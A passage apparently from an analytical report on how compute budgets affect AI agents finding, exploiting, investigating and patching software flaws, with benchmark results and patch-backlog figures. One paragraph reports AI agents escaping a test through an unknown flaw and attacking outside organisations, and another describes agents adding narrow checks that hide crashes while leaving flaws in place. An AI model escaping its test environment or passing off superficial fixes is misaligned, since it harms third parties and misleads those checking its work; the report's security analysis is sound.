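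The agents started with the most promising files, so later runs probably found less than earlier ones, but Anthropic hasn't published the results in order. It gives one total each for OpenBSD and FFmpeg, and Stenberg gives no budget for the curl scan. Heelan's Linux test comes closest to showing how results change with the number of runs, since his eight successes can be used to estimate what fewer runs would have achieved. That estimate applies to one known flaw in a small piece of code.

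Anthropic and Mozilla could probably draw better curves from their existing logs by counting how many distinct, confirmed flaws they had after 100 runs, 200 runs and so on.

### What is known about attackers' spending

Attackers don't publish their budgets, but exploit prices show what some buyers could afford. Pesoli and colleagues cite reports that in 2024 the exploit buyer Crowdfense offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone zero-days (flaws that the software's developers don't yet know about) and up to $3 million for Chrome zero-days. The maximum Chrome price would pay for 150 searches as large as Anthropic's search of OpenBSD.

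150 such searches might not produce a Chrome exploit. Buyers pay these prices for exploits that work reliably on current devices and escape detection, unlike the two crude ones that Opus 4.6 wrote in the Firefox trials, which cost about $4,000 in total. But the prices suggest that governments and well-funded criminals could pay for far larger searches than the ones described here.

Many attackers have easier options than finding new vulnerabilities. In figures that Pesoli and colleagues collected, Verizon found that 20% of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability and 22% with stolen or misused credentials. The security company Mandiant put exploitation at 33% in its own investigations, ahead of stolen credentials and phishing. By the end of 2025, another company, VulnCheck, had confirmed attacks on only about 1% of the vulnerabilities catalogued that year. A larger supply of vulnerabilities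 may therefore make little difference to attackers who already have more than they use.

AI could help such attackers more by turning known flaws into exploits. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws, and it selected 40 that looked exploitable. It wrote working exploits for more than half of those. The flaws had all been patched for over a year, but an attacker could do the same with newer flaws on machines whose owners haven't yet installed the fix.

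Pesoli and colleagues report that Google counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025 and expects AI to speed up the discovery of flaws and the writing of exploits. The count covers the year before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and doesn't separate exploits built with AI from the rest, so it can't show how much compute attackers used.

Lbath and colleagues found in public records for 2026 that the number of disclosed vulnerabilities had more than doubled, with a growing share rated high or critical. The time between disclosure and attack had not yet changed noticeably. These findings are weak evidence about the return on compute, because nobody knows how much more people spent on searching in 2026.

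It is also weak evidence that attackers aren't using AI, since they have access to capable models. Lbath and colleagues found that open-weight models could discover and confirm flaws without human help within months of the leading closed models doing so. They also mention a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents used a previously unknown flaw to escape a test and attack Hugging Face and other organisations. The incident shows that AI agents can use new flaws against real targets, although no criminal directed the attack.

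Lbath and colleagues cite earlier research in which zero-day attacks, which use secret flaws, lasted 312 days on average before disclosure. An attack of that length that began when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 would become public in February 2027.

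## Attack and defence measured under the same budgets

The budget tests described so far measured attackers' work, or the search for flaws, which attackers and defenders both do. To learn whether compute helps defenders as much, researchers have to give the same agents equal budgets for attack and defence. Kassianik and colleagues made the most direct comparison, and concluded that attack and defence respond differently to spending. Their results support this less firmly than they first appear to. They also used the investigation of a past break-in as the defensive task, which has less in common with an attack than searching for flaws or writing patches do.

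### One agent on two kinds of task

The attack test was Cybench, a set of 39 challenges from four hacking competitions. The defence test was version 1 of Boss of the SOC (BOTS), a public exercise from the software company Splunk. A SOC, or security operations centre, is a team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks. BOTS has 31 scored questions about two incidents at a fictional company, a defaced website and a ransomware infection. The agent searches the company's logs for the answers and can look up outside information, such as who owned a web address. Each wrong answer reveals a hint, which lowers the score. In both tests, the agent attempted each task three times.

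Most attempts had a spending limit of $2.10. Kassianik and colleagues later applied a limit of $0.80 to the records of finished attempts, so an attempt that succeeded after spending $1.20 counted as a success only under the larger budget. This is a fair way to simulate a smaller budget because the agents didn't know their spending limit and so couldn't have adapted to it. Comparing both budgets on the same attempts also removes the random variation between separate attempts.

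The table shows the results for three models. Investigation scores are shares of the available points, and the ranges in brackets are 95% intervals for the gains.

| Model | Attack, $0.80 | Attack, full budget | Gain in points | Investigation, $0.80 | Investigation, full budget | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 18.8 (10.3 to 29.1) | 91.3% | 93.9% | 2.6 (0 to 7.1) |
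| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 10.3 (4.3 to 17.1) | 73.0% | 73.0% | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 2.6 (0 to 6.0) | 74.1% | 81.0% | 6.9 (1.6 to 13.6) |

Kassianik and colleagues also reran DeepSeek v4 Flash on the investigation with the spending limit doubled from $2.10 to $4.20. Its score rose by 0.9 points, with an interval from −4.9 to +6.9. Setting GPT-5.5 to higher reasoning effort raised its investigation score by 0.4 points and its costs by 14%.

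They attribute the contrast to how the extra money is spent. In an attack, it usually pays for more exploration and recovery from false starts. In an investigation, it often pays for more searches after the agent has overlooked the crucial log entry. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest investigation score with only about six tool calls per attempt, while DeepSeek v4 Flash made about 48 and scored 21 points lower.

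### Do attack and investigation really scale differently?

GPT-5.5 doesn't fit the pattern, since it gained more on investigation than on attack. One reason is that it had already solved 91.5% of the attack challenges for $0.80 or less, so it could gain at most 8.5 points there. Claude Opus 4.8 had similarly little room to gain on investigation.

A fairer comparison is the share of the remaining shortfall that the extra money removed. For GPT-5.5, that share was 31% on attack and 27% on investigation. It was 42% and 30% for Claude Opus 4.8, and 43% and zero for DeepSeek v4 Flash. By this measure, all three models gained more on attack than on investigation, but the difference is large only for DeepSeek.

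The $0.80 limit also affected the models differently, because they divided their spending differently between attack and investigation. GPT-5.5 spent an average of $0.36 per attempt on attack and $0.61 on investigation, so it probably had more investigations than attacks still running at $0.80. Claude Opus 4.8 spent $0.31 per attempt on investigation and, in a later run of the attack test, $0.81 on attack. DeepSeek v4 Flash again provides the best evidence for the paper's conclusion, because it spent similar amounts on the two tasks ($0.42 and $0.47) but gained only on attack.

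The test with the $4.20 limit is weaker evidence. DeepSeek's attempts cost $39.29 in total with that limit and $43.50 with the lower one, so doubling the limit didn't increase spending. A separate limit of 250 messages also stopped 14 of the 93 attempts under the higher spending limit, compared with eight under the lower one.

Investigation costs include outside services as well as compute. One record from an archive of web address ownership cost $1.29, so a single purchase could push an attempt past $0.80. Some of the gains on investigation may therefore come from buying a useful record rather than from more reasoning.

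The models could also answer many of the investigation questions without any tools. When Kassianik and colleagues gave them only the questions, GPT-5.5 earned 54.9% of the points and Claude Opus 4.8 earned 50.0%. In the main test, 23 of the 31 questions came with answers to earlier questions. With those answers but no tools, Claude Opus 4.8 earned 74.8%. Access to the logs and other tools added only about 19 percentage points to its score.

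A model needs almost no compute to give an answer it remembers or guesses. Such answers raise the score at small budgets and leave less room for improvement at large ones, so the return curve for a new incident could be steeper. Cybench is also public, but the check for remembered answers covered only the investigation questions.

Refusals distort the attack scores of some other models. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts at Cybench, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 and scored 9.4%. Refusals have little effect on the scores of the three models in the table, since GPT-5.5 refused seven attempts, Claude Opus 4.8 refused five in the later run, and DeepSeek v4 Flash refused none.

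After OpenAI verified the testers' account, GPT-5.6 Sol's attack score rose to 87.2%, but its investigation score fell from 91.4% to 78.8%, and Kassianik and colleagues can't say why. This 12.6-point drop is larger than any of the investigation gains in the table. Unexplained changes like this don't affect replays, which compare two budgets on the same attempts, but they could affect the test with the $4.20 limit.

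The study gives reasonable evidence that at least one model gains more from extra spending on hacking challenges than on this investigation exercise. Kassianik and colleagues present the defensive result as a lesson about designing tests, not as a final claim about real security teams.

### Investigation depends on what the logs recorded

A second test suggests that extra turns help agents investigate attacks at first, but soon add little. In *ExCyTIn-Bench*, Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025) simulated eight attacks on a fictional company and asked agents 589 questions about them. The agents had to search 57 tables of logs and could earn partial credit, up to a maximum score of 1. Scores rose sharply when the turn limit rose from five to 15, but changed little from 15 to 25. The score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from about 0.07 with five turns to 0.37 with 25.

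This fits the results on BOTS, where the strongest models nearly reached their best scores within about 20 tool calls. A replay that starts at $0.80 may miss the steep part of the curve.

Repeated attempts also helped. With one agent design, GPT-4o scored 0.354 with one attempt at each question and 0.563 with up to three, while the cost about doubled. But the testers used the correct answers to decide when to retry and which attempt to keep. A real investigator doesn't have those answers, and may not be able to tell a convincing but wrong account of a break-in from the right one.

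GPT-4o's score also depended on the available evidence. It scored 0.260 with all the logs, 0.213 when Wu and colleagues removed the alerts that existing security tools had produced, and 0.459 with only the alerts. That last score exaggerates the value of alerts, because Wu and colleagues used them to write the questions. Still, the drop without alerts suggests that an investigation is harder when earlier tools have missed the attack. If no log recorded an action, extra tokens can't recover it directly.

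Weak returns on analysis may also be partly temporary. In *CyberSOCEval*, Deason, Bali and colleagues (2025) asked models multiple-choice questions about malware and reports on attackers. Reasoning models, which generate more tokens before answering, had a smaller advantage over other models than they do in programming and mathematics. Deason and colleagues suspect that developers hadn't trained the models to reason about security analysis. If so, later models could make better use of extra tokens. However, the study compared different models rather than the same model at different budgets.

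### Finding, exploiting and patching the same flaws

Other defensive tasks are closer to the attacker's work. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) sets agents three tasks based on the same 40 flaws in 25 software systems. Each flaw had earned whoever reported it between $10 and $30,485.

In the detection task, the agent had to find any of a system's known flaws and write an exploit for it. In the exploit task, it also received a description of the flaw. In the patch task, it received the description and had to change the code so that the testers' exploit failed and the system still passed its other checks. Agents had up to three attempts at each task.

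The table gives success rates and costs per success for five of the eight agents. The costs per success are calculated from the reported token costs, on the assumption that those are totals for all 40 tasks of each type. The token costs for Codex and Claude Code are estimates.

| Agent | Found | Exploited | Patched | Cost per flaw found | Cost per exploit | Cost per patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
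| Codex with o3 | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% | $24.60 | $1.79 | $1.25 |
| Codex with o4-mini | 5.0% | 32.5% | 90.0% | $35.00 | $1.15 | $0.58 |
| Claude Code | 5.0% | 57.5% | 87.5% | $92.50 | $1.74 | $2.34 |
| Custom agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% | $101.50 | $2.33 | $2.75 |
| Custom agent with o3 | 0% | 37.5% | 35.0% | none for $368 | $13.07 | $21.29 |

For the four agents that found anything, finding a flaw cost roughly 20 to 60 times as much as patching one. These ratios are imprecise because each of those agents found only two to five flaws, but they suggest that the 2025 models needed most of their compute for discovery, a step that both attackers and defenders need. Once an agent knew about a flaw, exploiting it cost about as much as patching it.

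In BountyBench, Codex and Claude Code were better at patching flaws than at exploiting them, but this doesn't show that AI models generally favour defence. With the same o3 model, Codex patched 90% of the flaws and the custom agent only 35%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Codex and Claude Code were better at patching because their developers had built them for editing code. The results also don't provide a return curve, because they combine up to three attempts.

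When Zhang and colleagues told the agents which type of flaw to look for, the total value of the flaws found by all eight agents rose from $9,700 to $18,705. An agent without this hint could spend more to try each type in turn, but a standard catalogue lists nearly 1,000 types. Trying them all could cost almost 1,000 times as much and find about twice the value. A defender who knows which types are likely in their own software could get some of this benefit for much less.

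In the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, systems had to work without human help to find and patch flaws that experts had planted in real open-source software. According to IBM, seven teams' systems ran for about 143 hours on 53 projects. Together they found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, wrote 43 working patches, and discovered 18 real flaws that nobody had known about. The organisers checked the patches by hand after the contest (*PatchIsland*, 2026), so the patch count is more reliable than one based only on automatic tests.

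Each team had $50,000 in language model credits, according to *OSS-CRS* (2026), or about $350 per hour of the contest. Without spending controls, one system could use more than $1,000 an hour and run out in about 50 hours, so teams had to ration their compute. If all seven teams had spent everything, the credits would have cost about $8,100 per working patch, including the cost of finding the flaws. Any unspent credits would lower that figure, but it leaves out other computing costs. The contest totals don't show how many more patches a larger budget would have produced.

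### What larger budgets add to patching

Software can check an exploit more reliably than a patch. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) calls a patch plausible if it passes the available checks, which typically means that the input that first triggered the flaw no longer does so and that the program passes its existing tests.

This limits what repeated attempts can achieve. Suppose each attempted patch has a 10% chance of being correct and a 30% chance of being plausible but wrong. An agent that stops at the first plausible patch will end up with a correct one at most 25% of the time, because one in four plausible patches is correct. More generally, if c is the chance of a correct patch and w the chance of a plausible but wrong one, the success rate after k attempts is

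c / (c + w) × [1 − (1 − c − w)^k].

In this example, it is 10% after one attempt, 23% after five and never more than 25%. An attacker with the same 10% chance per attempt and a reliable oracle would succeed within five attempts 41% of the time, and that rate would keep rising with more attempts.

A larger search can even reduce the number of correct repairs. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes a study of two older repair tools for which wrong but plausible patches outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. The tools found fewer correct repairs when they searched a wider range of possible patches and accepted an early plausible one. Those ratios may not apply to AI agents, but the same problem can arise whenever an agent tries many patches against an incomplete check.

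The most careful test of patching budgets shows only small gains. In *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents 213 flaws in C and C++ programs, along with the source code and an input that made each program crash. The researchers chose flaws whose causes lay outside the functions listed in the crash report, so agents had to trace the problem through the code. The researchers then tested each patched program on other crashing inputs and on ordinary inputs, and compared its behaviour with that of a version they had patched correctly.

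Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol stopped the original crash in 97.2% of tasks but passed all the tests in only 59.2%. In half of the cases where it stopped the crash but failed the other tests, it had added a narrow check near the crash and left the underlying flaw in place. The table shows the results when Shen and colleagues raised the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task.

| Agent | Solved with $5 | Solved with $25 | Tasks that reached the $5 limit |
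|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.2% | 61.5% | 6.6% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 56.8% | 58.2% | 8.9% |
| OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash | 44.1% | 46.4% | 5.6% |

As on SWE-Bench Pro, most runs ended before they reached the limit (last column), even when the answer was wrong. This largely explains why raising the limit did little. The test didn't measure what would happen if the agent had to keep working or start again.

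Spending on different agents might help more. Together, the 11 agents in the study solved 69% of the tasks, compared with 59% for the best single agent. As in the Android tests, however, the group also made more attempts.

More money also can't make up for a poor design. The test included the top three systems from the AI Cyber Challenge, running on newer models. The best of them, Atlantis, solved 48.4% of tasks with up to $20 per task, while the leading general-purpose agents solved more with $5. Shen and colleagues attribute this partly to fixed procedures that Atlantis's developers had written for weaker models.

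*Learning from Repair Experience* (2026) is much more encouraging about repeated attempts. It tested agents on 230 publicly catalogued flaws. The agents learned from earlier repairs, and each round retried only the flaws they hadn't yet fixed.

| Rounds | Fixed with DeepSeek-v3.1 | Total cost | Fixed with Qwen3.5-Plus | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 (23%) | $76 | 131 (57%) | $137 |
| 2 | 82 (36%) | $141 | 184 (80%) | $206 |
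| 4 | 104 (45%) | $252 | 205 (89%) | $274 |

After eight rounds, DeepSeek-v3.1 had fixed 146 flaws, or 63%, for $415. Its success rate rose by about 16 percentage points per doubling of total spending, compared with 3.5 points on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks. Qwen3.5-Plus started with a higher success rate, but its gains levelled off sooner. Its first 131 fixes cost about $1 each, while the six it added in the fourth round cost almost $5 each.

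These gains may look larger than those in PatchBench partly because the models had more room to improve and partly because the agents retried instead of stopping at their first answer. But the number of fixes is only as reliable as the check that decided which flaws to retry. In PatchBench, checking only whether the original crash had stopped overstated success by a factor of 1.83 on average.

A defender may therefore gain more by using compute for better checks than for more patches. Shen and colleagues ran a fuzzer for 20 minutes per flaw to find more crashing inputs. When they tested the patches on these inputs, Codex's apparent success rate fell from 97.2% to 81.7%. A defender can run the same test before accepting a patch. Checking that the patched program still behaves correctly is harder, because the defender has no known correct patch to compare against.

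### Searching one's own systems first

The attack curves should apply most directly to defenders who look for flaws before an attacker does. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes the search mentioned earlier, which the institute ran on a copy of its own research platform. The attacking agents started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach data that a researcher shouldn't see.

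One model found a way to reach other users' data by combining five steps. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The model used less than £150 worth of tokens, and the whole two-week project used less than £1,000 worth. As with the OpenBSD search, the larger amount is the better guide to the cost of a similar search. Neither amount includes staff time.

AISI compared three methods. Having a model only read the source code was the easiest to set up but required the most human work. It produced a larger number of reports of serious problems than the other methods did, and experienced engineers had to sort through them because many were harmless or deliberate design choices. Having an agent probe the running system or a security researcher guide the model took more preparation. Both of those methods found the five-step attack and gave more conclusive results,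 because they could test an attack instead of only predicting that it would work.

A defender using the same method as an attacker still has some advantages. AISI could give its models the source code and let them probe a copy without disturbing real users. An attacker on the live system would also have to avoid detection. AISI's basic alert system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, but its more advanced monitoring detected unexpected network traffic and repeated attempts to obtain credentials.

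Based on its research with hacking exercises, AISI expects larger token budgets to uncover more problems. It didn't run this search at several budgets, so the project doesn't show how quickly returns would diminish on a system defenders had already searched once.

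## Checking, fixing and installing patches

A defender who finds a flaw is no safer until the machines attackers can reach are running a repaired version. Someone has to check the report, write a patch and test it. The developers then release the patch in a version people use, and the users have to install it. AI agents can do much of the early work in minutes or hours, but people still make several decisions, and release schedules and restarts often delay the later steps.

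| Step | What compute can speed up | What usually waits on people |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Reproducing the flaw and filtering out false reports | Deciding whether the behaviour is intended and how serious it is |
| Patch | Drafting a fix | Accepting the fix into the project |
| Test | Running tests and looking for more inputs that cause a crash | Judging whether everything else still works as it should |
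| Release | Adapting the fix to older versions | Deciding what to release and when |
| Installation | Very little | Restarting machines and scheduling maintenance |

### The cost of checking reports

SC Media describes a test in which Contrast Security, which sells other kinds of security tools, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 scan 1.8 million lines of code. The scan cost $315 in tokens and produced 3,560 findings. Contrast estimated that checking them all would cost $128,000 in labour, about 400 times as much as the tokens.

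The estimate assumes that an engineer earning $150,000 a year spends half an hour on each finding. That makes 1,780 hours at about $72 an hour, so the arithmetic is right. The estimate could be too high, because an engineer might dismiss many findings in a minute or two, or too low, because the hourly rate covers only salary. At the rates and checking times that Pesoli and colleagues assumed for the Firefox reports, the same work would cost between $178,000 and $1.8 million.

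The $315 also bought only a simple scan. Contrast estimates that a full multi-agent scan of the same code would cost $43,000 to $107,000. If that scan produced fewer but better findings, compute and labour might cost about the same.

Contrast also ran the simple scanner three times on 50,000 lines of code, and the runs agreed on only about 17% of their findings. Some recurring findings had a different severity rating each time, so a team can't safely save work by checking only findings rated serious. Low agreement doesn't prove that the findings are false, because an agent that finds each real flaw only some of the time would also produce it. If that is the cause, repeating the scan would find more real flaws but also produce more reports to check.

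More compute can reduce the amount of checking people have to do. Contrast had three models review 523 findings from Claude Opus 4.7. The models confirmed 14.9% as real and left 57% for a person to review. About half of those left for review were false. If the team trusts the models' other verdicts, people have about 300 findings to review instead of 523.

Help Net Security's *$20 per zero-day is already the WordPress plugin reality* gives a measured time for checking flaws by hand. Researchers from TrendAI and CHT Security built an AI system that found more than 300 critical flaws in WordPress plugins in 72 hours, for about $20 each. Plugin code is often poor, so flaws elsewhere would probably cost more to find. Each check took 30 to 60 minutes, or at least 150 to 300 hours in total. At Contrast's rate of $72 an hour, a check would cost $36 to $72, about two to four times as much as the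 compute.

That ratio is far smaller than Contrast's 400, largely because the WordPress system used much more compute on each result. It tested every suspected flaw on a running copy of the plugin, which removed more than 80% of the false reports before anyone saw them. Contrast spent about 9 cents in tokens per finding and left all the testing to people.

### What maintainers receive

In late 2024, maintainers of open-source software mostly complained about nonsense bug reports. According to TechRadar's *Open source software users are being hit by AI-written junk bug reports*, Seth Larson, who triages security reports, warned that reports of invented flaws were wasting volunteers' time. By spring 2026 the reports had improved. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Greg Kroah-Hartman, who helps maintain the Linux kernel, as saying that all open-source projects were now getting AI-made reports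 that were good and real. Stenberg said he was spending "hours per day" on reports to curl.

Better reports can mean more work for maintainers, who can discard a false report but have to fix a real flaw. Many projects have few people to do this work. Tom's Hardware's *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* describes a survey in which 11 of 23 critical projects had one or two maintainers.

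In October 2026, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends AI-generated reports that no human has reviewed to projects that ask for them. Human checks at Anthropic had become a bottleneck, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026). Maintainers no longer have to wait for those checks but must check the reports themselves, so Anthropic intends the service for teams that can already keep up with serious reports.

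Reviewers reached very different results on two samples of the scanner's reports. Penetration testers, who break into systems with permission, assessed 97 findings from an early version, all rated high or critical. They judged that 85 were valid and new, 11 were valid but duplicates, and one was wrong. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), curl's developers had assessed 25 of 34 published reports by November. They decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and rated the other six as low severity.

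The difference probably comes partly from who judged the bugs. A tester can confirm that a bug is real, while a maintainer decides whether it endangers users, as Mozilla did with Anthropic's Firefox reports. The curl sample is also small, and many people had already searched that project for bugs.

Severity ratings show a similar gap. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) covered 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, confirmed 90.6% as real but only 62.4% as high or critical, below the 89% agreement on severity in April's smaller sample. Overrated reports matter because maintainers use severity to decide what to fix first.

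Some projects now limit which vulnerability reports they accept privately. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), curl has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only as public issues since 26 October, because of what its developers call an "avalanche" of reports. This spares the developers from handling those reports confidentially, but it also lets attackers read them.

### The backlog at Project Glasswing

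Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for finding flaws in important software before attackers do. It began in April 2026 with searches by Mythos Preview. At that time, developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws. Anthropic (2026) has since kept a public dashboard for the open-source part of the work. The table compares the dashboard's November figures, which include other Claude models, with those from May. The May counts of reports and patches come from a copy posted on a mailing list run by Openwall (2026).

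| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Potential flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of reported flaws | 6% | 12% |
| Patched, as a share of potential flaws | 0.4% | 1.7% |

Most of the potential flaws hadn't reached a maintainer by November. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009 as real, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of the reviewed findings to maintainers. Some of the rest are duplicates, and Anthropic blames limited capacity for the delay in reporting others. It had sent maintainers another 3,225 findings without outside review.

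Between May and November, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and patched about three. At that rate, patching the 4,458 remaining reported flaws would take nearly four years. The true wait is probably shorter, because many reports are recent, maintainers won't consider every report worth fixing, and Anthropic may miss unannounced patches.

Anthropic said in May that a high- or critical-severity bug took two weeks on average to patch. That average can't include bugs that nobody has fixed yet, so it makes patching look faster than it is. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report bugs more slowly because they needed more time to write patches.

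VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, counts only 217 fixes. It says that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings between September and November but just 15 fixes. KIberblick traced the difference between 217 and 629 to two counts that Anthropic publishes. The 217 are findings marked "fixed" in a public ledger, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch. The larger number is the better measure of repairs, but both are small compared with the number of findings.

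Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines the more than 1,600 duplicates in the ledger as repeats of Anthropic's own findings. They show that the search produced the same flaws more than once and that someone had to identify the repeats. VulnCheck instead takes them as a sign that other people found and fixed the same flaws while Anthropic's findings were pending.

Organisations patch faster when they own the code. Companies using Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, patched more than 2,100 flaws in their own software in its first three weeks. Anthropic says they were fast mainly because they didn't have to report the flaws to volunteer maintainers. It didn't publish the number of companies or the severity of the flaws, so the comparison with open-source projects is rough.

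Careful checking before reporting may also help. KIberblick, which runs its own small AI search, reported 120 findings to 15 projects after checking each one and preparing evidence that maintainers could reproduce. It says the projects have fixed 80% of them. KIberblick chose the projects and reported the figure itself, but 80% is far above Anthropic's 12%.

### How a published patch helps attackers

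Attackers can use a patch to find the flaw it fixes. They compare the old and new versions of the program, see which lines changed and work out what the old version did wrong. They can then target any machine that still runs the old version. This is harder with closed-source software because they have to compare compiled programs, which lack names and other useful details.

Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, tested how well Anthropic's models turn patches into exploits. They gave the models 18 patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine, without the test that accompanied each fix or the confidential bug report. Each model had three attempts per patch, of 3 million tokens each. Mythos Preview triggered 14 of the patched flaws. Starting from those results, it built working exploits for eight, the first in under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours.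 Claude Opus 4.8 triggered 11 flaws but built only two exploits.

The second test used 21 flaws in the core of Windows, and the models had no source code. Mythos Preview triggered 18 of them within six hours, for about $2,200 in total. It turned eight into exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, for $15,700, or about $2,000 each. Opus 4.8 triggered 15 flaws but completed no exploits.

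These results cover only part of an attacker's work. The Firefox test, like Anthropic's earlier Firefox trials, left out the rest of the browser's defences, and the Windows exploits require an account on the machine. An attacker would also have to find targets and avoid detection.

Costs are lower in tests with broader collections of flaws. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes CVE-Genie, a system of several AI agents that reproduces published vulnerabilities. It gathers the vulnerable code, the patch and any security advisory, rebuilds the software, and writes an exploit and a program to check it. It succeeded on 428 of 841 flaws, at an average of $2.77 per flaw. If that average covers failures too, each success cost about $5.44. An earlier manual project needed more than 3,600 hours to reproduce 368 Linux flaws, or nearly ten hours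 each.

Quantro Security (2026) claims a 72% success rate on 3,029 published flaws, with a median cost of $2.83 and a median time of 11 minutes for a verified exploit. Quantro sells security services and used its own system. Loginsoft, the company that verified the results, also supplied data for the study. The most expensive exploits could have cost much more than the median.

| Test | Flaws | Successes | Reported cost |
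|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Genie, published flaws | 841 | 428 (51%) | $2.77 per flaw, average |
| Quantro, published flaws (vendor's claim) | 3,029 | 2,183 (72%) | $2.83 per exploit, median |
| Mythos Preview, triggering Windows flaws | 21 | 18 (86%) | about $120 per success |
| Mythos Preview, taking control of Windows | 21 | 8 (38%) | about $2,000 per success |

The gap between $3 and $2,000 exists mostly because the second goal was harder. CVE-Genie only had to show that a flaw was real, and some advisories already included instructions for triggering it. To take control of Windows, the model had to get around several protections. Even $2,000 is a small cost for a criminal group that can use one exploit on many machines.

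VulnCheck tracked 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic and found attacks on only two. That may change as more attackers gain access to capable models, and when an exploit costs little to develop, even an obscure flaw is worth attacking.

### How long release and installation take

A published fix can put users at risk before they can install it. Mozilla publishes fixes in its source code before it releases them in Firefox, and the median gap for the patches that Xiao and colleagues studied was 19 days. They calculate that Mythos Preview could have produced its first exploit 18 days before the fixed version of Firefox came out. Mozilla has since switched from monthly to roughly weekly small updates.

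Some security fixes exist in a project's main code but not in a released version. The security researcher Roi Nisimi discusses these gaps in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026). Searching for them used to be very hard and is now easy, which helps both attackers and the projects that need to close them.

Windows Autopatch is a fairly fast update service for organisations, but after a patch is released it typically takes seven days to offer it to 90% of enrolled devices, and it forces a restart only on day 11. Xiao and colleagues say companies often take many weeks or months to fix flaws.

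The table shows why faster exploits matter most to organisations that already patch quickly. It gives the share of machines still unprotected when an exploit is ready, assuming that machines install the patch at a steady rate. The two longer exploit times match past attacks that Xiao and colleagues cite. The public exploit for the Citrix Bleed flaw took about two weeks in 2023, and the WannaCry attack came 59 days after Microsoft's patch in 2017.

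| Time until the exploit is ready | 90% of machines patched in 7 days | 90% of machines patched in 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 85% unprotected | 98% unprotected |
| 14 days | 1% | 58% |
| 59 days | almost none | 10% |

An organisation that installs patches within a week was nearly safe when an exploit took two weeks to write. If an exploit takes 12 hours, most of the organisation's machines are still unpatched when it is ready. Using more compute to write the exploit even faster would expose few additional machines, because few install a patch in the first hours. Once exploits are that fast, the number of exposed machines depends mainly on how quickly people install the patch.

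### Shortening the path

Defenders can use AI to speed up several of these steps. The most reliable gains so far come from testing a finding before anyone reads the report. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL told Help Net Security that an engineer can verify a report right away when it includes a working exploit. But tests can't settle some questions. Steven Yu of TrendAI says that a person sometimes has to decide whether a feature is intended or malicious.

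AI can also write the patch. OSS Scanner includes a proposed fix when it has one. Quantro says its system produces a remediation in 14 minutes, but didn't say in its announcement how many of these remediations work. Claude Security suggests a fix for each finding, and SecurityWeek reports that a person must approve the fix before deployment.

That approval matters because about four in ten of the best agent's apparently successful patches in PatchBench were wrong. Better models will probably lower that rate. It is less clear how often maintainers accept AI-written fixes, because the patch count on Anthropic's dashboard does not separate patches its models drafted from those people wrote.

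A correct patch also needs a maintainer who will accept it. In *Open-source maintainers have thankless—but essential—jobs*, Higgins reports that Phil Estes, an engineer at Amazon's cloud division, calls working with existing projects the tricky last step, because open source has depended on trust between people. If an unfamiliar contributor sends 50 AI-written patches, a volunteer has to review them all.

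IBM and Red Hat have committed $5 billion and 20,000 engineers to Lightwell, a project that repairs open-source software and adapts the fixes to older versions that customers still run. The project fixed more than 400 flaws in Java libraries in the months after its June 2026 launch, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*.

Anthropic's support is mostly compute. When it launched Project Glasswing, it offered up to $100 million in model credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. In August it added $35 million in credits, which The Next Web (2026) reports will go partly to patching flaws in widely used projects and automating that work. Credits can pay for drafting and testing patches, but volunteers still have to find time to review them.

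Automatic updates can shorten the last delay, which is installing the patch. Firefox downloads fixes in the background and needs only a restart, and Microsoft can apply some Windows patches without one. Industrial controls and medical devices are harder to update, because many have fixed maintenance windows or depend on the manufacturer for new software. For software in general, Xiao and colleagues recommend reducing the number of exploitable flaws by rewriting critical parts in languages that prevent memory errors or adding protections that block whole types of exploit.

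## Whether defenders find the flaws that attackers would find

Fixing a flaw prevents an attack only if an attacker would have found the same flaw. Defenders therefore need tools that can find roughly the same flaws as attackers' tools, and they have to find those flaws before attackers do.

Small gaps in a defender's coverage matter when an attacker can find several flaws. Suppose a defender has a 90% chance of having fixed any given flaw that an attacker would find, independently of the others. The chance that the defender has fixed all of them is 90% if the attacker would find one flaw, 59% if five, and 12% if 20.

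### Can more attempts replace a stronger model?

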